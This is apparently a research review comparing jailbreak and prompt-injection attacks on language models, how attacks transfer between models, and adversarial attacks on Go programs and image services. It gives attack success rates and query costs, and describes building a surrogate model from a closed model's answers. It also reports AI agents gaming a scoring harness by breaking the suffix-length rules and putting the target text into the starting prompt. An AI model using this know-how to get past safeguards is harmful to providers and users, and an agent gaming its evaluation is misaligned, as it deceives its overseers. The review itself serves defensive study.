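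|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Token probabilities | 89% | 98% | 82% | 97% |
| GCG | Gradients, then token probabilities | 28% | 70% | 36% | 10% |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | 22% | 67% | 1% | 2% |
| PAIR | The model's replies | 13% | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| BEAST | Token probabilities | 10% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

Of the five methods, only GCG needs the weights, which it uses to compute gradients. Random search succeeded three times as often as GCG and used the least computation for its success rate, so an attacker choosing among the five would gain nothing from the gradients. GCG did well on Vicuna, one of the models its inventors had used, but poorly on most newer models.

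Random search had a specially written prompt that GCG lacked, and that prompt may account for much of its lead, so the result doesn't show that gradients are useless. The budgets weren't strictly equal either, because each attack had its own stopping rule. The two other attacks that use token probabilities did worse than GCG, so the type of access is a poor predictor of which attack will do best.

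Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found a similar result in a larger comparison, *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. They tested 16 black-box attacks and four that they class as white-box only on the same five open models, each with roughly 6 to 8 billion parameters. With no attack, the models answered 36% of the 100 harmful requests harmfully, so the raw success rate includes harmful answers they would have given anyway. The researchers therefore also measured induced harm, the share of requests that got a safe answer before the attack and a harmful one after it.

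| Attack | Class in the survey | Success rate | Induced harm | Logged calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFUZZER | Black-box | 84.6% | 52.4% | 1.9 |
| IFSJ | White-box only | 72.2% | 40.3% | 2.7 |
| AutoDAN | White-box only | 60.9% | 33.7% | 165.7 |
| COLD | White-box only | 27.8% | 12.3% | 52.7 |
| PAIR | Black-box | 27.4% | 2.8% | 1.0 |
| GCG | White-box only | 8.2% | 3.8% | 16.4 |

Induced harm averaged 22.5% for the four white-box attacks and 21.2% for the 16 black-box attacks. The strongest attack was GPTFUZZER, a black-box method that uses a second model to vary existing jailbreaks.

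The white-box average also combines two kinds of attack. COLD and GCG, which follow gradients, did worst of the four. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and IFSJ searches at random among sets of examples. Both judge candidates by the victim's probabilities, so an attacker with gray-box access could in principle run them. Boreiko and colleagues treat AutoDAN as runnable with gray-box access and note that only GCG needs white-box access. The survey's white-box label could therefore lead readers to wrongly credit AutoDAN's success to access to the weights.

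GCG's 8.2% is lower than the 36% that the models reached with no attack. Its suffixes apparently disrupted these small models so much that they failed to answer requests they would otherwise have answered. The search was also very short. Even if each logged call was a full step of 512 trials, 16.4 calls would be about 8,400 evaluations, or 3% of the number in the original design. The 8.2% therefore doesn't show how well GCG works with its full budget.

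Details of the set-up can easily change an attack's success rate by more than the gap between the two classes. When Hong and colleagues changed only the helper model in one black-box attack, its success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 27% to 61%. In their tests on the open models, attacks that use language models to search for or refine prompts led the other groups by 3.9 percentage points, but trailed them by 2 points when GPTFUZZER was left out. They conclude that their results don't support a stable ranking of the groups.

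### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

These comparisons mostly use attacks as their inventors published them. A determined attacker would adapt the attack to the target, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke most of the 12 defences they studied. They could use gradients, reinforcement learning, the search guided by a reader's scores, or human attackers, and for each defence they picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

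Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data, and against Circuit Breakers, which trains it to resist jailbreaks. Meta-SecAlign, an open 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injections, let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but the marks-guided search succeeded against it 96% of the time. That search also got past most of the separate filters the team tested.

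The search always succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Meta-SecAlign is based, with a median of 14 queries. Against Meta-SecAlign it needed 37. The special training therefore more than doubled the queries needed for a successful attack, but 37 is still very few. The attacker also had to run a large commercial model at its highest thinking setting to write the candidates, and the query count doesn't include that computation.

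Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced, and looks for actions that the agent repeats. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON beat it 76% of the time, and a search given a full description of the method beat it 95% of the time. A company that publishes the design of its defence may therefore help attackers even if it keeps its model private.

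The researchers collected human attacks through an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. They could compare people directly with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which an outsider often can't do with a real product. However, they couldn't see the model's weights or probabilities, and nobody told them which defences they might face.

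The paper has less evidence against gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The researchers consider gradient attacks unreliable mainly because, in earlier experience, the attacks were slow, needed a lot of computation and tuning, and often did worse than skilled people. These are fair criticisms of the methods available in 2025, but they might not apply to better ones.

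### AI agents that write gradient attacks

Panfilov and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. They gave the agents the code and results of 33 published attacks, nearly all of which use gradients, and a program that scored any new attack under a fixed compute budget. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and tried again, usually without human help. Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers repeated the experiment with agents based on three other models.

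In the main experiment, the agents had to find a string of 15 tokens that made a model produce a particular string of 10 random tokens, rather than jailbreak it. Because the targets had no meaning, an attack couldn't succeed through clever wording. Claude developed its algorithms on three small open models, and the researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, where the attacker had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction.

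The best algorithms from Claude and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, each succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best published method succeeded on 82%, even after the researchers tuned its settings with a standard program. On a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign with 8 billion parameters, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The agents had never worked on either version. Their algorithms carried over, but running them to produce a suffix still required Meta-SecAlign's weights.

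Panfilov and colleagues saw few new ideas in these algorithms. The agents mainly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted their settings. Claude's best algorithm builds on a method that starts with blends of tokens and gradually forces them into real ones, the general approach that had failed for Zou and colleagues in 2023. Claude got its average loss on the development targets down to 0.12 when it started with the published library of 33 methods, but no lower than 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection.

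The agents sometimes looked for loopholes instead of better attacks. In one run, after Claude stopped finding legitimate improvements, it began to use longer suffixes than the rules allowed and to start each search from the previous winner. These changes improved its score during development but not on new targets. An agent based on GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text into the starting prompt. People still had to check whether higher scores came from better attacks.

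### Gradients at an equal compute budget

The same project contains the closest thing to a fair test of gradients on text. Panfilov and colleagues ran the methods on five open models with random targets, giving each method the same amount of computation and counting gradient methods' backward passes toward that total. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this allows roughly 290,000 evaluations of such short prompts, slightly more than GCG used in its original design. Lower losses are better.

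| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's best algorithms | Yes | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, after tuning | Yes | 2.51 |
| GCG, after tuning | Yes | 3.26 |
| GCG, original settings | Yes | 4.43 |
| LLS, a genetic algorithm | No | 10.51 |
| Random search | No | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N | No | 15.73 |

The four methods without gradients did much worse than GCG on average. They need only the probability of the target text, so this effectively compares white-box with gray-box access. Gradients clearly help when the task is to force a model to produce text it would otherwise be unlikely to produce. The table shows how far each method got with a fixed budget. It doesn't show how much longer the gray-box methods would have needed to match GCG, so it can't be used to calculate how many times faster the search is with access to the weights.

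Methods with the same access also differed a great deal. LLS beat seven of the gradient methods, the worst of which, COLD, had an average loss of 17.77. Reading more of the model's internals didn't always help. A variant of I-GCG that also uses the model's intermediate activations had an average loss of 4.92, compared with 3.43 for the ordinary version.

Random search ranked first in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison and near the bottom in this one, although Panfilov and Jonas Geiping worked on both studies. The tasks explain much of the difference. For the test with random targets, the researchers removed everything designed specifically for jailbreaks, including random search's written prompt and its focus on the first word of the answer. They warn that a poor score here doesn't necessarily mean a method is weak.

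A jailbreak elicits text that the model could easily write but has learned to withhold. An attacker can get this text mostly by framing the request well, and people know a lot about framing. Framing doesn't help make a model output a string of random tokens, so the attacker has to rely on search. Gradients therefore probably help most when the attacker needs an odd, exact output, and least when a persuasive prompt would be enough. Such a prompt would work for many harmful agent actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, because the agent can already do them.

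Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time without gradients, using a median of 37 queries, so an attacker doesn't need the weights to defeat this model's training. Panfilov and colleagues broke it every time using gradients and a compute budget large enough to evaluate a 100- or 200-token prompt tens of thousands of times. The two results don't show which approach is better, because Nasr's team was trying to make an agent take harmful actions, while Panfilov's was trying to make the model print an exact word.

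*Claudini* weakens the claim that gradient attacks on text are unreliable. They were unreliable partly because they needed long, tedious tuning, which AI agents can now do. Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can achieve. If they are right, weights will become more valuable to attackers as agents improve, because a downloaded model gives an agent an exact score to optimise and as many attempts as its computers allow.

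The improvement from 82% to 100% came from better algorithms, since the old and new methods both had full access to the weights. The agents might have improved gray-box attacks by as much if the researchers had asked them to.

### The comparison nobody has made

Recent studies still tend to represent each level of access by a single attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, uses PAIR for black-box access, random search on token probabilities for gray-box access and AutoDAN for white-box access. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model withstands a variety of attacks, but not to measure how much access helps the attacker.

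Casper and colleagues' test on GPT-2 did keep the general method the same, but that model is small and old by current standards.

The set-up in *Claudini* would allow a much better test. Researchers could run the same agents against the same victim with the same compute budget three times, once with gradients, once with only the victim's token probabilities, and once with only its text output. They would need to include realistic tasks as well as random targets, since the two seem to require different skills. They should also count the computation that the agents themselves use, which a budget for running the victim leaves out.

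## Why an attack on one model sometimes works on another

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text and reply in text, and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. Earlier results had suggested that VLMs would share weaknesses, because pictures altered to fool one image classifier tend to fool others, and Zou and colleagues' jailbreak suffixes transferred between language models.

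### Image jailbreaks that didn't transfer

Most of these VLMs combine a vision network, a language model, and a small connector that turns the vision network's output into vectors the language model can process alongside the words of the prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues used gradients to alter a picture until a vision-language model (VLM) gave harmful answers to many different requests. Every picture jailbroke the VLM it was made for in fewer than 500 steps, but none worked on any other VLM, even one with the same vision network or the same language model. Pictures optimised against eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as those made for one and jailbroke all eight, but they still failed on every VLM outside the group.

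The next targets were closely related to the attacked model. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, trained on extra data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model |
| The attacked model itself after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with 30% without an attack |
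| Same starting weights, but with the connector trained on its own first | No transfer |
| A close relative of eight models attacked together | Near the maximum, except when the target's connector had been trained on its own first |

Two more passes through the same data were enough to undo most of the attack. The researchers say they found no transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

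### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that an attack on the input can mislead more than one model because it changes the text or pixels, which are the same for every model. An attack on the representation changes the activations inside one model. It may do nothing to another model, even one that gives the same answers, because the two can arrange their activations differently.

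They prove this for a simple pair of networks. The original network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its output with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The other network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), the same representation rotated in H-dimensional space, where Q is a rotation (or reflection). Its output weights are Qᵀw, which cancel the rotation, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

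1. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both networks output w · φ(x + δ). The attack does the same harm to both.
2. If the attacker instead adds δ to the activations, the original network's output changes by w · δ, but the rotated network's changes by w · (Qδ).
3. For a given size of change, the strongest attack on the original network points in the direction of w. The share of its effect that carries over is R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖², which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy.
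4. If the rotation is random, R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H. Since R is as likely to be negative as positive, its mean is zero and its variance is 1/H.

The open language models Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B have 4,096 dimensions (H = 4,096). At that size, the standard deviation of R is 1/64, or about 1.6%, and its average absolute value is about 1.25%. An attack on the activations would therefore typically lose almost 99% of its effect, and half the time the remainder would push the output the wrong way. By the paper's formula, the chance that R exceeds 10% in either direction is less than three in a billion.

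Input attacks transfer perfectly in the proof only because the two networks compute the same function. No two separately trained models do, so the proof doesn't predict how often these attacks transfer in practice. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the rotation. An attacker who knew it could add Q⁻¹δ to the rotated network's activations and get the full effect. Researchers have done something similar with steering vectors, which are directions that make a behaviour more likely when added to a model's activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes experiments on the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families in which a vector converted from one model to another with a linear map usually worked about as well as the second model's own vector. *Linear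 Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) applies the idea to steering a large model with vectors found in a small one.

These conversions don't help an attacker against a closed system. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) explains that one such method compares the two models' internal vectors for 100,000 tokens, so it needs both models' weights. The attacker would also have to insert the converted vector into the target's activations, which a service that accepts only text and pictures doesn't allow.

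### Tests on real models

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Changes to the input pictures fooled the other classifiers about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Changes to the activations worked just as well on the attacked classifiers but much less often on the others. Changes to the first layer's activations were a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. Attacking up to seven classifiers at once didn't improve transfer.

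For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. They optimised 80 vectors to make one model answer harmful requests, then fed the same vectors to other models whose activations had the same number of dimensions. The vectors hardly ever made the other models' answers more harmful. However, the soft prompts also varied a lot in how well they worked on the original model, which weakens this evidence and which the researchers list as a limitation.

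A further experiment supports the explanation more strongly. The team made 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Soft prompts made for one version consistently worked on others, often just as well. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, while for independently developed models it was below 0.05. But some of the independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Like the networks in the proof, these pairs have similar representations that point in different directions.

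To test whether VLMs resist attacks in general, the team returned to text-only attacks. They used GCG to develop suffixes on two VLMs at a time and tested them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed every time on one VLM and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger between VLMs built on the same language model, while the choice of vision network hardly mattered. So VLMs can share weaknesses, and the obstacle in the earlier study had something to do with the images.

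Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a change to the language model's activations than like an input, because it arrives as vectors from the connector. This stretches their definition, since a picture is an input to the VLM as a whole, and two VLMs that computed the same function would be fooled by the same picture. The researchers' measurements support a narrower claim, that separately trained connectors seem to process an adversarial picture so differently that its effect is lost. No two VLMs represented the same pictures similarly immediately after the connector. When the researchers skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks did transfer.

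### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

The two-network proof assumes that both networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why models trained by different people should make the same mistakes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trace one cause to how networks store information. A network usually represents more features of the world than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Strengthening one feature then slightly strengthens or weakens others. An attacker can combine many small changes to seemingly irrelevant features so that their side effects add up to a wrong answer.

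The changes that work depend on how the directions overlap, which depends on the training data. The researchers trained small networks, with fewer dimensions than classes, to pick the largest of several sums. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the inputs, the networks learned almost identical arrangements and 98% transferred.

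They also proved that rotating a network's whole representation leaves the best attack on its input unchanged, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues' proof. Two models whose features overlap in the same pattern can therefore share input weaknesses even if their activations are not aligned. Image classifiers trained from different starting points developed similar patterns of overlap, but Stevinson and colleagues caution that overlapping features are only one possible source of adversarial examples.

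Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a related idea on 20 open language models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and sampled ten answers to each. They measured a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the source model, and counted it as a success on the target model if at least one of the ten answers scored half the maximum or more.

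Researchers measured how similar two models were by recording each model's activations for 10,000 harmless prompts, finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, and counting how many of those neighbours the two models had in common. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so this measure captures the kind of similarity that should matter for input attacks.

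Across all 380 source–target pairs, a jailbreak's strength on the source predicted its success on the target better when the models were more similar. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but was sometimes good for dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often have the same developer and training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. To test whether it does, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models and fine-tuned the source model in each to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks transferred better in all three, including suffixes that GCG had optimised on the imitating model.

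An attacker can build a better surrogate for a closed model by fine-tuning an open model on the closed model's answers to ordinary questions, which its provider sells to everyone. This weakens the protection that private weights provide. The provider would see many queries but no harmful ones.

### How the target learned to refuse

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found much less transfer than these results might suggest. They used GCG to develop suffixes on the same groups of open models as Zou and colleagues, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes worked on some models but not others, depending heavily on how each model had learned to refuse.

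Six of the 13 models had been trained partly through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. The suffixes rarely worked on these six, and on three of them the average increase in harmful answers was zero. Most of the models on which the suffixes did work had learned only by imitating example answers. Such models often refuse plain harmful requests, so they can look as safe as preference-optimised models until someone attacks them.

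In Meade and colleagues' tests, GCG suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which had the same developer. But GCG also had little success when used directly on these models. Suffixes optimised on the larger model increased its own harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points, so they had little effect to transfer. Random search usually succeeded against the smaller model in Boreiko and colleagues' tests, so Meade and colleagues' result is evidence about GCG suffixes, not about every attack on models trained this way.

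The two studies also measured different things. Meade and colleagues counted how many more harmful answers a suffix produced, using one answer per request. Angell and colleagues measured whether the jailbreaks that worked on the target tended to be those that scored highest on the source, which can be true even if only a few work on the target. Angell and colleagues' prompts also included role-play, translation and other tricks people can write by hand, which may carry over more easily than strings of meaningless tokens.

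In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined model activations to find what distinguishes a suffix that transfers. They generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then computed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A suffix was more likely to work on other requests if it pushed the activations further away from this direction. The similarity between the new request and the original one made little difference.

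Suffixes made on a small Llama 3.2 model worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 worked on the Llama model. Qwen 2.5 was also easier to jailbreak. A suffix strong enough to jailbreak a resistant model may be more than strong enough for a weaker one, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that images made to fool adversarially trained image classifiers fool other classifiers more often than images made using ordinary ones. Its explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely on general features of objects, which other networks also use. A developer who hardens an open model this way may therefore also give attackers a better surrogate for developing attacks on other models.

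### Does more internal detail make an attack less portable?

Gupta and colleagues' results imply that attacks are least portable when they depend most on white-box access. Soft prompts and changes to the activations require control of the model's internals, and they rarely work on an unrelated model. PGD and GCG attacks should be more portable because they need the weights only to find the attack, which the attacker then delivers as an ordinary picture or piece of text.

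An adversarial image can be fitted too closely to one model to fool another. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) argues that attacks that follow the gradient for many steps rarely transfer because they exploit peculiarities of one network's weights. Several early studies had found that single-step attacks transferred better, although they were weaker on the attacked model. But *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) reports that the multi-step attack transfers better if it runs for enough steps.

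Using the surrogate's internal activations to design an attack can help it transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) describes a method that adjusts an adversarial image to have a larger effect on one of the surrogate's middle layers, which improves transfer. Ball and colleagues tried something similar with text by making GCG also favour suffixes that push activations away from the refusal direction. At the best setting, the success rate on a small Llama model rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a large relative gain on a very low base. This result measures transfer to other requests on the same model, not to other models. Both methods use internal information to design an attack on the input, so they are consistent with Gupta and colleagues' explanation.

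#### Attacking many surrogates at once

An attacker can also avoid fitting one model too closely by optimising against several surrogate models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to training a model on more data. Each surrogate serves as a training example, and the target is an example the attack hasn't seen. If the surrogates were a random sample of all models, the gap between the attack's average loss over all models and the best possible value would shrink in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates.

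In their experiments, the attacker changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels and had to produce a chosen wrong label. With up to 64 classifiers as surrogates, the success rate on unseen classifiers followed the formula:

success rate = α log T + C

The constants α and C depend on the target model and the chosen label. For a given model and label, each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points, though this has to stop before 100%. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove the formula, because publicly available classifiers trained on the same pictures aren't a random sample.

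An attack that used the gradients of 64 models kept transferring better as models were added, so using more internal detail doesn't always make attacks less portable. But adding models doesn't always help. Schaeffer and colleagues got no benefit from using eight unrelated vision-language models, and Gupta and colleagues got none from attacking the activations of seven classifiers. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of many surrogate models can point in conflicting directions and cancel out when averaged, which stops the search unless the method corrects for it.

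Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. When Liu and colleagues tested their pictures on three open VLMs, transfer again improved with the number of surrogates, but the pictures only had to make the VLMs name the wrong object. A universal jailbreak is much harder because one picture has to make a model comply with any harmful request.

#### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

The strongest challenge to Gupta and colleagues' account of pictures came from Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They used one open VLM to make a universal jailbreak picture, then tested it on five others, including some from unrelated developers. On one standard set of harmful requests, the picture succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 6% with no attack and about 5% for two earlier image attacks.

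Some of this success came from the text that accompanied the picture. One target, LLaVA, complied with 91% of requests when given the text alone. On the other three targets compared, the text alone succeeded about 4% of the time and the text and picture together about 46%, so the picture contributed too. Cui and colleagues conclude that earlier image jailbreaks failed to transfer because they were fitted too closely to their surrogates.

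Differences between connectors make transfer harder but don't prevent it. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to transfer attacks partly because the methods available in 2024 were limited, so VLM developers can't rely on poor transfer as a defence.

#### Private models built on open ones

An attack should transfer most easily when a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private. An attacker can't read the company's version but can study the model it came from. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested this situation with models derived from Llama 2 7B Chat, training simple classifiers to predict from the original model's activations which jailbreaks would also work on fine-tuned versions. The predictions were right at least about 75% of the time on a version the classifiers had never seen. An attacker could use them to choose which jailbreaks to try, and so send fewer suspicious queries to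 the private model.

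## Do attacks found on open systems work on closed ones: Go programs and vision models

Someone who finds an exploit on an open system can use the attack unchanged on a closed one or adapt the idea to the new target. In Go, the unchanged attack seldom beat other programs, but adapted versions beat several. Unchanged image attacks now fool closed commercial models most of the time, at least when the goal is only to make the model describe the wrong thing.

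### The KataGo attacker against other programs

Wang and colleagues tried their cyclic adversary, which beats KataGo by capturing a ring of its stones, on two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The test shows whether the attack works on separately trained programs, but because both are open, it doesn't show whether keeping a program closed would protect it. The researchers allowed Leela Zero up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo up to 80,000, enough for both to play at a superhuman level. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), compared with 97% against KataGo.

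Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary loses to amateurs. Its 13 wins therefore almost certainly came from a weakness that the programs share with KataGo. The difference between 6.1% and 3.5% means little with so few wins.

One reason for the low win rates is that the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. Whenever Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo played a move that KataGo wouldn't have chosen, much of the adversary's planning was wasted. Building and capturing a ring can take well over a hundred moves, so the plan has many chances to fail.

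The adversary may also have learned too narrow a version of the trick. An experienced Go player, commenting on the LessWrong post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, suggested that the adversary had memorised particular move sequences for setting up the ring. Results from different versions of KataGo fit this explanation. For much of its training, the pass adversary, which tricks KataGo into ending the game too early, won more than 90% of games against both KataGo's final network and a much older checkpoint. After further training against the final network, its win rate against the checkpoint fell to about 22%, even though the checkpoint was the weaker player.

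### People using the same idea

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the cyclic adversary's games and then played without computer help. He used the adversary's trick of luring the program into forming a ring and then capturing that ring. He also had to make the capture certain before the program started defending the ring, and to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

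The strategy doesn't depend on any particular reply. If the program plays somewhere unexpected, a person can find another way to complete the ring, while the adversary's search still models its opponent as KataGo.

| Attacker | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary, unchanged | Leela Zero, up to 40,000 visits | Won 8 of 132 |
| Cyclic adversary, unchanged | ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | Won 5 of 142 |
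| Pelrine | JBXKata005, a bot on the KGS server | Won 14 of 15 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Won the published game |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. According to *Human games*, a page of game records on the team's website, Pelrine captured the ring even in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat almost any opponent.

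The KGS result is weaker evidence of transfer because JBXKata005 is a customised version of KataGo. It does show that someone can learn an exploit from an open program and use it on a copy that a stranger runs, without seeing that copy's scores or practising on it thousands of times. A company that builds a service on a downloaded model is in the same position as that stranger.

Pelrine's games against Leela Zero are better evidence that the idea works on other programs. Pelrine won six of nine games, while the adversary won eight of 132. Nine games are too few for a precise win rate, and Leela Zero searched less against Pelrine than against the adversary. But the difference is so large that Pelrine was very probably using the weakness more effectively than the adversary had.

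The trick may not require expert skill. One contributor to RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary amateur level, who had reported exploiting the same weakness two months earlier.

### Why other Go programs have the same weakness

KataGo's creator, David Wu, wrote in that thread that he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo in about 2020 or 2021, when people first noticed the problem with rings, and that all of them misjudged the same kind of position. He added that the moves needed to reach such a position could differ between programs because the programs have different playing styles. This would explain why a fixed attack transfers badly between programs that share a flaw.

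Wu's account also shows that people can know about a misjudgement without having a way to exploit it. People knew that these networks misjudged rings at least a year before Wang and colleagues trained a program that could reliably lead KataGo into making a ring.

Wu suspected that the cause was the convolutional network, which all these programs use. Such a network passes information across the board in small steps, from each point to its neighbours. When he edited positions by hand, adding a connection that closed a group into a ring produced the large errors, but surrounding a group did not.

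Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself and reached about the level of the best human players. The original cyclic adversary still won 2.5% of its games against the program at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78%, even though the program now searched 128 times as much. Pelrine also beat the program.

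Convolutional networks therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think the remaining possible causes are self-play training and deep learning in general. If they are right, a company could train a Go program entirely in private and still end up with the same weakness.

Like earlier Go programs, the transformer program also played badly in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, describes its games against two professionals. It lost one game after falling behind in this opening. KataGo's developers had corrected the weakness with specially constructed training positions, but the new program was not trained on them. It won the rematch, in which the professional agreed to avoid the opening.

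According to the same page, Pelrine chose his strategy against the transformer program by copying a shape from some of the original adversary's rare wins against it. So even an attack that succeeds only 2.5% of the time can give a person a useful example to learn from.

### Closed Go programs

Two well-known closed Go programs are FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent, and Golaxy, from Beijing Shenke Technology. Wang and colleagues list FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai among the programs that people outside their team have beaten with the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues say the attack also works on Golaxy, and they think both closed programs probably follow the same design principles as the open ones.

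These statements don't include scores, search settings or a count of failed attempts. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a post from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes FineArt as having a similar blind spot, but a program that misjudges a ring can still be hard to lure into forming one. The evidence is enough to conclude that keeping the weights private didn't remove the flaw from FineArt, but not to estimate how often an attacker would win.

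An attacker who can see only a closed program's moves would probably do better to learn the strategy and play it than to retrain the adversary.

### Early attacks on commercial image services

An altered picture is easier to transfer than a Go-playing program because the attacker makes it once, and it doesn't have to respond to anything the victim does.

In 2017 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues queried an online image classifier, trained their own surrogate on the labels it returned, and used the surrogate's gradients to make pictures that fooled the original. This method needs no open release, since the attacker trains the surrogate. In the same year, Yanpei Liu and colleagues made pictures to fool several open classifiers at once, and some of the pictures also fooled Clarifai, a commercial service. Their method needs open models but no queries to the service until the final attempt.

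Attackers can also do without a surrogate. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of things it detects in a picture with a probability for each. They called this black-box access, but it is gray-box access as defined here. Their method, SimBA, repeats a simple test:

1. Choose a small change at random, such as making one pixel slightly redder.
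2. Add the change to the picture and query the service.
3. Keep the change if the probability of the original labels falls. Otherwise try subtracting it, and discard it if that doesn't help either.

An attack succeeded if it removed all three of the service's top labels for the original picture. SimBA did this for 70% of 50 pictures, using at most 5,000 queries per picture. Guo and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per thousand queries, so 5,000 queries cost $7.50. In one example, the attack changed the service's top label for a picture of camera equipment from "camera accessory" to "weapon".

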